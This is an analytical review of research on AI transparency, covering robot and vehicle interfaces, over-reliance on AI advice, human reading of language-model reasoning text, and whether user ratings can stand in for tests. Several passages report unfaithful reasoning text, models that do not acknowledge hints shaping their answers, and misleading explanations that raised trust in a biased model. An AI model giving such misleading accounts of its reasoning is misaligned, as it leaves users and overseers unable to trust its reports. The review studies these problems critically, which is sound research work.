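Later comparisons make the trust result look less general. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed this and similar experiments for the Australian defence department's research organisation. According to the review, Mercado and colleagues found higher trust only when the display included uncertainty, whereas Selkowitz and colleagues found that showing the agent's reasoning raised trust and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further.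 *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also reports no further increase from adding uncertainty. Information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in two studies by Wright and colleagues, further information made operators perform worse. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm people.

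In another experiment with unmanned vehicles, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that performance rose when the interface showed uncertainty, while perceived usability seemed to fall. A designer who relied on the usability ratings might have removed the information that was helping operators perform better. The study also reports greater "reliance" on key parts of the interface, but this is not the same as following the agent's advice. For example, an operator may rely heavily on a display of uncertainty to decide when to refuse a plan.

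### Two people and nine robots

When two people share control of a group of robots, each needs to know what the other person and the robots are doing. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, had 18 students work in pairs with nine real robots. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area and could score up to 8 points. The students gave commands on tablets, which overlaid virtual objects on the camera's view of the room.

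Every pair played four games, each with a different display:

- *None*: no information from the robots.
- *Central*: each robot's task and direction, drawn on the robot itself, along with the other person's commands.
- *Peripheral*: panels of icons for the robots and objects, and a log of the other person's recent actions, at the edges of the screen.
- *Mixed*: both central and peripheral information.

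The mixed display was everyone's favourite. Its preference score was 72, the highest possible if 18 people each give 4 points to their first choice. But the teams' points totals did not differ significantly between the displays (*p* = .135), so there is no good evidence that the preferred display also worked best.

There is no good evidence that it wasn't, either. The two people in a pair shared a score, so the comparison rests on only nine teams. The teams also improved from one game to the next as they got used to the robots, which added noise even though the researchers randomised the order. Teams that played without information after using other displays scored the same as before or worse, despite the extra practice. This suggests that some information helped, but it doesn't show that any of the three informative displays was better than the others.

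Patel and colleagues nevertheless call the mixed display the "overall winner in terms of performance". They ranked the four displays on each measure, gave 4 points for first place down to 1 for last, and added up the points. The mixed display got 43.5, the central one 40, the peripheral one 39 and no information 17.5. These add up to 140, which is what 14 measures would produce, and exactly 14 measures showed a significant or nearly significant difference. All 14 are questionnaire scales and none are game scores, so the "winner" is the display with the best ratings.

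Even in the ratings, the mixed display did not always come first. Overall trust was highest for the peripheral display. People rated the central display highest for understanding what the robots were doing and why, and the mixed display third, ahead only of the display with no information. The mixed display came first for understanding the other person's intentions and actions and for following the progress of the game. The order of the three informative displays is uncertain in each case, because the reported tests show only that the four displays were not all rated alike. Still, people can prefer an interface for reasons other than how well it explains the robots.

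The study measured "awareness" by questionnaire too. The researchers could have tested it by stopping the game and asking what a particular robot was doing, or by timing how long people took to notice a fault. They plan to measure reaction times in later work.

### A car that misnames what it sees

Passengers have less to do than operators and often make no decisions, but their trust and feelings of safety still matter because people who feel unsafe may refuse to ride. In *A transparency paradox*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) asked whether passengers feel safer when a self-driving car's explanations hide its mistakes. At the University of Oxford, 39 people took three simulated rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality headset, while the car spoke its explanations aloud.

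On one ride, the car's explanations were abstract. It called every vehicle a "vehicle", pedestrians "road users" and a red light a "traffic sign", which was vague enough to hide any mistakes in what it had detected. On the other two rides, the explanations were specific. On one, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong (it called a car a van). On the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong, including one in which the car said it was moving because the traffic light was off when the light was green. None of the errors affected the driving, and the car obeyed the rules of the road and avoided collisions on every ride.

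| Average for each ride | Abstract explanations | Specific, about 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (out of 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (out of 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking control (out of 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses when confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Passengers felt almost equally safe with abstract explanations and with specific ones that had 5% errors, although Omeiza and colleagues had predicted that they would feel safer with abstract ones. Perceived safety was significantly lower on the ride with 50% errors than on the ride with 5%. The difference between the 50% ride and the abstract ride was about as large but not significant, though a rough calculation from the published ranks puts it close to significance (*p* ≈ .06 after correcting for multiple comparisons).

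Anxiety was clearly higher on the ride with 50% errors than on either of the others. The article also reports a significant difference in the urge to take control between that ride and the abstract one (*p* = .017). It describes this *p*-value as corrected for multiple comparisons, but the number matches the uncorrected test, and the corrected value would be about .05.

So passengers' feelings tracked the errors they heard, but could not track errors that the abstract wording concealed. The experiment doesn't show how strong this effect is, because no ride combined abstract explanations with a known error rate of 50%. If passengers on such a ride had felt as safe as they did with 5% errors, that would have shown directly that vague explanations can keep confidence high in a car with poor perception.

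The car drove equally safely each time, so the lower safety ratings were wrong as judgments of the ride. But passengers may have been rating the car itself, which would make the lower ratings sensible, because a vehicle that mistakes pedestrians for cyclists could easily make a dangerous decision on another road, since the two move differently. We can't tell from the questionnaire which they were rating, though some passengers seem to have separated the ride from the car. One said that the false explanations made them feel slightly anxious and want to take over, but that the vehicle still felt safe.

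Passengers also couldn't act on their feelings by taking control, so the "takeover" measure is a rating and not a measure of reliance. The button presses are behaviour, but they too express a feeling, and they correlated only weakly with perceived safety (−.31). A stronger test would let people take over, and would include situations where the car's mistake mattered and others where it didn't.

Several passengers complained that the vague wording was unclear. It would be a worse choice for a remote operator deciding when to step in or an engineer looking for faults, because both need to know that the system mistook a car for a van.

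### Following right and wrong advice

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, measured how often people followed an AI when it was right and when it was wrong, which the Oxford study could not do. In their online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave an initial answer, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. About half also saw an explanation of how the car's features had influenced the recommendation. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time, and participants got no feedback.

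On average, participants changed 0.6 answers from wrong to right and 1.0 from right to wrong, so by this count the AI left them with about 0.4 fewer correct answers. That partly reflects the AI's poor performance and the way the measure works, since people can be misled only on questions they first got right.

The table shows how each measure correlated with the two kinds of switch.

| | Switches to the right answer | Switches to the wrong answer |
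|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency | .16 | .14 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | .17 | .26 |
| Holding the AI responsible for the outcome | .19 | .32 |
| Having seen explanations | .04 | .11 |

People who found the AI more transparent were a little more likely to follow it both when it was right and when it was wrong, which does not help when the AI is right half the time. Those who trusted it more were at least as prone to follow bad advice as good. Perceived transparency and trust correlated strongly (.77), while Silva and colleagues found a correlation of .56 between rated explainability and trust.

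Matschak and colleagues argue that perceived transparency has two opposing effects on over-reliance. In their statistical model, among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent switched to wrong answers less often. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more switches to wrong answers. The standardised effects are −.26 for the direct path, +.21 through trust and +.22 through responsibility, for a total of +.17. The protective effect is less certain, because the three ratings overlap so much that few people combine high perceived transparency with low trust, and because the simple correlation between perceived transparency and switches to wrong answers is positive.

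The experiment also gives weaker evidence about explanations than the paper suggests. Participants were randomly assigned to see explanations or not, and seeing them did increase perceived transparency. But it had no clear effect on switches to wrong answers, since the correlation of .11 could easily be chance (*p* ≈ .14 by a rough calculation). The study shows more firmly that people who *rated* the AI as transparent followed it more, but those ratings were not randomly assigned. Someone generally well disposed towards AI may give high ratings and follow advice readily, without one causing the other.

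*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* is even less informative because it records only perceptions. It surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated an AI system they had chosen. People who felt they understood the system tended to trust it more. Those who trusted it more tended to report better "trust calibration", and those who reported better calibration said they relied on it more. The last two links are strong (standardised coefficients of .63 and .60).

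"Trust calibration" here means people's belief that their trust fits the system's performance. Someone who accepts every chatbot answer without checking could sincerely report good understanding, well-placed trust and heavy reliance. The survey states that it can't show whether anyone's trust was actually calibrated or their reliance appropriate. That would require records of when each system was right and what its users did, which nobody had for the 342 self-chosen systems.

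## Reasoning text from language models

Many language models now write *reasoning text*, a step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought or reasoning trace. Users may be able to read it when deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. Suppose a user asks how far James runs in a week if he does 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. The model may write "Okay, let's see", restate the problem, multiply the numbers, check the result, and then answer 540 metres.

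Reasoning text appears to show the model's process for two reasons. First, it can affect the answer, because a language model produces text one piece at a time and each new piece depends on everything before it, including what the model has already written. Models do answer more accurately when they write reasoning text. Second, it sounds like a person thinking aloud, with words such as "Hmm" and "Wait".

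Neither reason guarantees that the text is faithful to the process that produced the answer. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) points out that developers train models on such text mainly to improve their answers, and rarely require the text to be correct or understandable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also seem to show users a summary instead of the original text, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

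### Removing one sentence at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influence later ones. They first had to find out which sentences really do:

1. Two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, wrote reasoning text for 15 school maths problems, all of which they solved.
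2. The researchers took a target sentence from the text and deleted one earlier sentence, leaving everything else before the target in place.
3. The model wrote the target sentence again from the shortened text. It always chose the likeliest continuation, so chance could not change the result.
4. Another language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were in meaning, on a 10-point scale. A rating of 2 or less counted as a dependency and a rating of 8 or more as none. The researchers left out anything in between.

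In symbols, let $T$ be the text before the target, and let $N(T)$ be the sentence that the model writes next when it has the problem and $T$ in front of it. The target depends on an earlier sentence $s$ if

$$N(T) \not\approx N(T \setminus s)$$

where $T \setminus s$ is the text without that sentence and $\not\approx$ means that the two results differ in meaning. The method can't test the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply write that sentence again.

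Participants saw the problem, the text up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences, only one of which influenced the target. In the question about James, the target was "Each sprint is 60 meters."

| Option | Marked sentence |
|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
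| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

As a hint, participants also saw how the target sentence would begin without the influential one: "So first, maybe I should find ...". The correct answer is C, although a reader would naturally pick B because it contains the fact that the target repeats. The model still wrote that each sprint is 60 metres when the researchers deleted B, but it went on to something else when they deleted C.

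### What 80 readers got right

The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 of these questions and got 29.0% right on average, when guessing would give 25%. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science or engineering and people already familiar with reasoning text did no better than others. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

Participants also rated how well they expected to do, from 1 to 5. These ratings had almost no relation to their scores (a correlation of −.09, not significant). This is the study's only comparison of an opinion with a test, and it is weak because people apparently gave the rating before they had tried any questions, and because scores were so close to guessing that there was little for any rating to predict.

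Participants averaged 29% overall, but they got 37.8% right on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on text from Qwen3. Individual scores on the DeepSeek questions had a standard deviation of 16.6 percentage points, whereas by a rough calculation luck alone would produce about 10 if everyone were equally good at the task. Some people therefore seem to have read DeepSeek's text considerably better than others, which is hard to reconcile with the "universal failure" that Levy and colleagues describe. The gap between the models might be noticeably different with other questions, because there were only about 25 for each model and people often chose the same answer. Whether one popular answer was right could move a model's average by about 2 points.

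On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer. The preprint's abstract says that these majority answers were right 42% of the time, while the main text says 40%. Ten right answers out of 25 make 40% and eleven make 44%, so 42% can't be the figure for 25 questions. (It would fit 10 out of 24, perhaps from an earlier count.)

Forty per cent is low for answers that most readers agreed on, but it is higher than the average participant's score. If the popular answers were unrelated to the correct ones, we would expect about 6 of the 25 to be right, and the chance of getting 10 or more would be about 7%. Agreement between readers may therefore carry a little information about the model, and Levy and colleagues go somewhat too far in calling it "a shared illusion".

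### Is deleting one sentence a fair standard?

The main difficulty is that reasoning text repeats facts. The 60 metres figure appears in both the problem and sentence B, so the model can still use it when B is deleted. If two sentences supply the same fact, deleting either one alone changes nothing, and the method records both as unimportant, even though deleting both might change the target completely.

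Another question shows how this can penalize a sensible reader. Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose the sentence that gave the "four times", which was scored as wrong. That fact was also in the problem and in the sentence right before the target, so the model could do without one copy. But repetition doesn't fully explain the result, because the correct answer, "Seattle has 20 sheep", also repeated something already in the text.

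Some dependencies are much stranger. In a problem about the price of glasses, the model reached a total and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted the opening words, "Okay, let's see", which came 17 sentences earlier, the model stated its conclusion without checking. A reader would not expect this effect from the meaning of those words. The result supports the preprint's suggestion that models use language by different rules from ours.

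But it might also be a near tie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 51% likely to check its work and 49% likely to conclude. A deletion that shifts these to 49% and 51% changes what the model writes, so the method records a dependency. A deletion that lowers the chance of checking from 95% to 60% has a far larger effect, but the method records nothing because the sentence stays the same.

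Other researchers have since used standards that avoid some of these problems. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each part of the text changes the probability of later parts, so a near tie doesn't count as a large effect. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) deals with repetition by altering the numbers in a step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the text short at successive points and estimates the model's confidence in its answer at each one.

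The last two methods measure the effect on the model's answer, but Levy and colleagues measured the effect on one later sentence. A deletion can easily change the next sentence without changing the answer. Without "let me break this down step by step", the model would probably still have reached 540 metres, by a slightly different route. Someone who wants to know why it answered 540 needs the three numbers and the multiplication, and so has a good reason to pick B. The test is convincing evidence that people can't predict how a deletion will change the model's wording, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

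The choice of simple arithmetic adds to the doubt. The researchers reasonably wanted problems that participants could follow without special knowledge, but every fact in a problem this easy is already in the question, and the model may hardly use its reasoning text. The researchers also took targets only from the first 20 sentences, where a model is often still restating the problem and planning. In a harder problem, later sentences would use intermediate results that appear only once, and readers might spot those dependencies more easily. Readers did spot one in an example from the study, where the target was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" and the most common choice, "Let me calculate 25% of 16", was correct.

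Readers might equally do worse on harder problems, where the text can be far longer. Levy and colleagues expect their finding to hold in other domains, but this is a guess, because Wei and colleagues found notable differences in the structure of reasoning text between models and between domains. Both models in the test date from 2025, so the 29% may not apply to newer ones. Repeating the test requires the full reasoning text and a way to make the model continue from an edited version, which outsiders lack for models such as Claude and ChatGPT.

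### Asking people about four kinds of text

Bhambri and colleagues asked people for their opinion of reasoning text and set no test. Each of their 100 participants read five questions about overlapping dates, such as which employer a woman had worked for during her time at another company. Participants also saw the facts, the model's answer, and one of four kinds of text, with 25 people in each group:

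- *Raw text* from DeepSeek-R1, which typically went through every employer on the list, compared dates, and worried about whether the question wanted one answer or two.
- *A summary* of the raw text by another language model, in under 100 words.
- *An explanation* that a language model wrote after the answer.
- *Verified text*, which named the type of overlap and the facts needed to answer. A program had generated such text from the known solution, so it was correct by construction.

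Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then rated how demanding the task was.

| | Raw text | Summary | Explanation | Verified text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could anticipate the next steps or conclusions ..." | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I understood how the model reasoned | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| It helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
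| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Raw text came last on every line, although people were slightly more likely to agree than disagree that they could follow it. Its length is probably a large part of why it came last. The verified text was two sentences long, while the raw text for the same question could be a couple of hundred words or more.

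The statistics need some caution. The paper calls these figures medians, but they must be averages, since a median of whole-number ratings could hardly be 3.48. Some answers may also be missing, because 25 people who each gave one whole-number rating of mental demand could not average 4.65 (25 × 4.65 is not a whole number). An earlier report of the same study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), gives a *p*-value of .00022 for the first line of the table, but the test statistic beside it (*U* = 176.5) would give about .008 for two groups of 25. The basic result is probably still right, because the gap between raw and verified text is more than a point on a 5-point scale.

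The researchers also trained four small models on each kind of text and tested them on new questions about dates. In three of the four, raw text led to the most accurate answers. Verified text led to the least accurate, with summaries and explanations in between. For the three models with published figures, training on verified text gave 39.6%, 52.9% and 82.0% correct answers, compared with 44.7%, 60.3% and 82.9% after training on the answers alone.

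So the text that people liked least was usually the best training material. This mismatch gives developers a reason to write separate explanations for users. But it isn't a mismatch between perceived transparency and measured interpretability, because a text's value for training another model doesn't measure how well people understand it. Comparing these ratings with the 29% doesn't show one either. Levy and colleagues tested people, while Bhambri and colleagues asked a different group for ratings, and one group read about sums while the other read about dates. Nobody in either study both rated a text and took a test on it.

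### Faithfulness that readers cannot see

Bhambri and colleagues measure what they call "faithfulness" with the two statements about gaps and consistency with the facts. A reader can check whether a text skips a step or contradicts the facts on the page, but can't tell whether it reflects the process that produced the answer, because the reader can't observe that process. The verified text scored highest on both statements even though it began as the output of a program that looked up the solution.

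One of the after-the-fact explanations shows the problem more directly, because its reasoning differs from DeepSeek-R1's raw text. In the raw text, the conclusion was that a Canadian politician held two other posts while he sat in parliament. The explanation was presented as the reasoning behind the answer, but it included only one of the posts, on the grounds that nobody could sit in both chambers at once. It reads well, and a participant who rated it as free of gaps could not have known that this argument was missing from the raw text. Palod and colleagues cite a similar result from Sharma and colleagues, who found that users who saw one explanation at a time trusted unfaithful ones as much as genuine ones.

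Researchers can sometimes catch unfaithful text by checking whether the answer follows from it. Bhambri and colleagues did this with small models they had trained to state the type of question and the relevant facts before answering. On one set of reading puzzles, the models gave a right answer after flawed text in 71.5% of cases, and a right answer after correct text in only 22.6%. About three quarters of the right answers therefore came after text that didn't properly support them. The standard was strict, because each puzzle needed about three facts and the text counted as correct only if every part was.

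In a more extreme case, the researchers trained models on false text paired with right answers. One question asked where a man had worked during his time at Haigazian University. A model wrote that it needed to use the fact that he had worked at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered that he had worked at the History Museum of Armenia. That answer can't have come from following the text, so text can look like the basis for an answer without being the basis. But these were small models trained to write falsehoods, and the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

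Reasoning text can also influence an answer and still be a poor account of how the model reached it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning text of three models and compared their answers with and without the hints, over 45,000 samples in all. It found that the reasoning text affected the answers but the models did not acknowledge its influence. Usefulness and faithfulness therefore need separate tests, as they do for a rule that predicts a game-playing agent's moves but misdescribes how it chooses them.

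In a later paper, *R2IF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) treated ratings as conclusive evidence of interpretability. They trained models to use software tools. A model that looks up the weather in San Francisco, for example, has to choose the right tool and write the city in the format the tool requires. The R2IF method rewards a model for correct tool calls and for reasoning text that explains each entry in the call. Eight evaluators rated the text on five tasks, using the four headings from the study of dates, including "faithfulness". The researchers call the results "direct evidence" that R2IF makes reasoning text more interpretable.

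The paper also reports a technical measure for the same models. The researchers gave each model's reasoning text to a second model and recorded how much the second model's success rate changed. The table shows the average of the four ratings and the change in success rate, in percentage points, on two sets of tasks.

| How the model was trained | Average rating (out of 5) | Change on the first set (BFCL) | Change on the second set (ACEBench) |
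|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 2.91 | −20 | −44 |
| Rewards for correct calls only | 2.51 | −12 | −39 |
| ToolRL, an earlier reward design | 2.93 | −18 | −39 |
| R2IF | 4.81 | +5 | −28 |

Both measures rank R2IF first, which counts in its favour, but they rank the other models differently. The model rewarded only for correct calls got the lowest ratings, yet on the first set its text reduced the second model's success less than the text of the other two did. R2IF had an advantage on the technical measure because its training rewarded text that helped the second model, but its text still made that model considerably less successful on ACEBench.

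Neither column measures faithfulness, which is whether the model relied on the text it wrote. The technical measure tests whether the text is useful to another model. Eight people rated R2IF's text much clearer, which is good evidence of perceived transparency, but Cheng and colleagues would need to test readers to show more than that.

### Testing and asking the same people

Three studies from 2026 collected both ratings and test results from the same people. The tests covered whether people could judge a model's answers or find its errors. None repeated the harder test of whether readers can tell which sentences influenced which others.

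Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each of five conditions, to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were right. The participants knew enough to follow the text but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The third column of the table is calculated from the published figures in the other two.

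| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

The paper's numbers don't strongly support its conclusion that reasoning text is "persuasive but not informative" and that only the arguments for and against really helped. With the full reasoning text, people accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only 2 points more of the wrong ones, and they made as many correct judgements as people who saw both sides. If reasoning text were merely persuasive, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen about as much as acceptance of right ones. The small size of the groups is a better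 reason to doubt that reasoning text helped. The best two conditions beat the answer alone by less than 7 points, or about 1.3 standard errors, so we can't be confident that anything helped.

Participants rated the reasoning text and its summary as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, although the full text tied for first on the test. A designer who relied on the ratings would drop the full text. The ratings may still be accurate, because they and the test measure different things. A person can use a long, rambling text to judge whether an answer is sound and still find it a poor guide to the model's process.

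In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats for GPT-5's answers on 50 participants. The formats included a bare answer, plain step-by-step text, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 solved in all six formats, then planted a single error in some of the texts for participants to find.

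People preferred reasoning presented as plans and smaller problems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text, which they also rated higher for trust and interpretability. With the preferred formats, they more often flagged correct text as wrong, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check. Their interpretability ratings therefore matched how well they found errors, but their preferences did not.

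The errors differed slightly between formats because, on factual questions, the researchers planted them in only two of the six, including the one with smaller problems. They therefore report results for each type of question separately. The texts were also short, averaging fewer than four steps, so the findings may not apply to the long, untidy text of a model like DeepSeek-R1.

*Graphionale* (2026) found the clearest reversal. It compared written reasoning with graphs of the same kind of reasoning, on verbal problems and on visual puzzles. On verbal problems, the graphs reduced over-trust and helped people correct errors, but people were less satisfied with them and felt they had learned less. On visual puzzles, the graphs made people worse at judging when to trust the model, but people rated them as more satisfying, engaging and helpful. Several of these differences in ratings are weak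 evidence alone (most of the *p*-values lie between .01 and .05), but within each type of problem they point the same way.

People found the graphs more demanding on both the verbal problems and the visual puzzles. They liked the graphs less on the verbal problems but more on the visual puzzles, so extra effort did not always lower their opinion of the graphs.

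## Can ratings replace tests?

An engineer with two versions of a robot's screen can get users to rate both in a morning. A fair test of whether users can predict what the robot will do takes much longer to write, because someone has to work out the right answers. If users reliably gave higher ratings to the version that helped them predict the robot better, the engineer could skip the test.

Medical researchers have a similar problem. It can take years to find out whether a drug helps people live longer, so trials often measure something quicker, called a surrogate endpoint. One famous failure was the use of irregular heartbeats as a surrogate endpoint in heart attack patients. Patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them, so doctors had good reason to expect that the drugs would save lives. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia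 Suppression Trial in the late 1980s, patients who took the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

Doctors could use the correlation among patients to identify who was in danger, but not to predict what a drug would do, because a drug can affect survival in ways unrelated to the heartbeats it suppresses. Ratings can fail in the same way. People who say they understand an agent may well understand it better than other users do, but a new design can raise everyone's ratings through friendlier wording without improving their understanding. The hypothetical hospital could therefore buy the worse of two phone interfaces even though ratings correctly ranked each interface's users by understanding.

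### What a substitute has to do

Ratings can replace tests for comparing designs if the design with the higher average rating nearly always also has the higher average test score. To check this, researchers need both ratings and test scores for many pairs of designs. Data from a single design isn't enough, however many users it covers.

The relation between designs has to be strong. If $\Delta R$ and $\Delta T$ follow bell curves centred on zero and have a correlation of $\rho$ across pairs of designs, the chance that they have the same sign is

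$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

If ratings correlate at .5 with measured interpretability, an engineer who chose between two designs by their ratings would pick the more interpretable one 67% of the time. Even a correlation of .9 would raise this to only 86%.

The relation between ratings and understanding also has to hold once designers aim for high ratings, since some of the easiest ways to raise a rating don't affect understanding. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when shown misleading explanations than when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias. Even if a questionnaire such as TOROS passed every consistency check, misleading explanations could still raise its scores.

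### Do people give helpful explanations higher ratings?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked whether ratings of explanations predict how much the explanations help. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether a film review was positive, and another judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

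- *LIME* gives weights to a few words or details, based on a simple formula that imitates the model near one case.
- *Anchor* gives a rule under which the model would very probably make the same prediction.
- *Prototype* shows the most similar of a set of typical cases.
- *Decision boundary* shows a series of edits that would reverse the prediction.
- *Composite* combines all four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, students saw the model's prediction for one case and predicted its output for an edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer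 instead of the model's. Students also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for whether they showed why the system "thought what it did".

Before the explanations, accuracy was about 63% for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows how many percentage points it then rose or fell.

| Explanation | Reviews: change in accuracy | Reviews: rating | Incomes: change in accuracy | Incomes: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
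| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant (*p* = .014). When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes improved counterfactual prediction by 9.5 points (*p* = .03). Two of the 20 results were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. No group went through the cases twice without explanations, so part of any gain may also come from seeing the cases a second time.

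Hase and Bansal checked whether students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to be right about that case in the counterfactual test. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. They found no evidence that ratings predict how helpful an explanation is, but they acknowledge that there could still be a relation.

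But their analysis compares each student's rating with that student's answer, so it doesn't test whether better-rated designs are better. As a rough check from the table, ratings and gains across the five kinds of explanation correlate at about .50 for reviews and .54 for incomes, which mildly favours ratings. On incomes, LIME had the highest rating and the largest gain, but the composite had the second-highest rating and almost no gain.

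Five designs are far too few to establish a correlation of .5. The gains also have margins of error between 9 and 13 points either way, and chance alone could easily produce all the differences between them. The test therefore didn't establish any differences for the ratings to predict, so this study is weaker evidence against ratings than its conclusion suggests.

One of its examples shows why a convincing explanation may not help. For a positive review, Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for the prediction. A student could reasonably find that clear and rate it well, but the edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and the student had to guess.

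### When people make the decisions themselves

In experiments with plates of food, also from 2020, Buçinca and colleagues tested examples of similar plates and lists of ingredients on both a proxy task and the real decision. The AI judged 75% of the plates correctly.

| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision (183 people)** | | |
| Trust rating out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
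| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding about the food (65 people)** | | |
| Trust rating out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Another 19 people made decisions with the AI's recommendations but no explanations. Compared with them, people who saw explanations trusted the AI more (3.56 against 3.17), found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26) and felt they understood it better (3.84 against 3.67). They also gave more correct answers, 74% against 68%. The ratings and the test agreed here, so an engineer who used ratings to decide whether to include explanations would have chosen correctly. The reported *p*-value of .02 overstates the evidence for the gain in accuracy, because the analysis treats some 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent.

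Ratings were a worse guide for choosing between the two kinds of explanation. People deciding about the food preferred the ingredients but caught more errors with the examples. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results, which makes this mismatch more credible.

Still, the two designs were about equal in overall accuracy. With the AI right 75% of the time, the figures in the table give about 73% correct answers with ingredients and 74% with examples. If the rates in the table stayed the same for a more accurate AI, ingredients would give higher overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. This threshold is very rough, because the 3-point advantage of ingredients when the AI is right could be chance. The trust ratings therefore favoured the design that was worse for catching the AI's errors, though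 not clearly worse for overall accuracy. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the designs (*p* = .51), so they did not indicate which was better for either purpose.

Preferences also changed with how the researchers ran the study. When 11 people thought aloud while making the same decisions, eight preferred the examples, as people had on the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made the participants think harder about the explanations. Eleven people are too few to establish this, but if it is right, a rating from someone concentrating in a laboratory may not even predict how the same person would rate the system at work.

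### Making an explanation worse on purpose

The explanations in both of these studies differed in several ways at once, and the studies are now six years old. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the accuracy of the explanation. The 200 participants saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had labelled A or B, depending on whether one short stretch contained an added peak or an added valley. A heatmap pointed to that stretch, but participants still had to look at the curve to work out the label.

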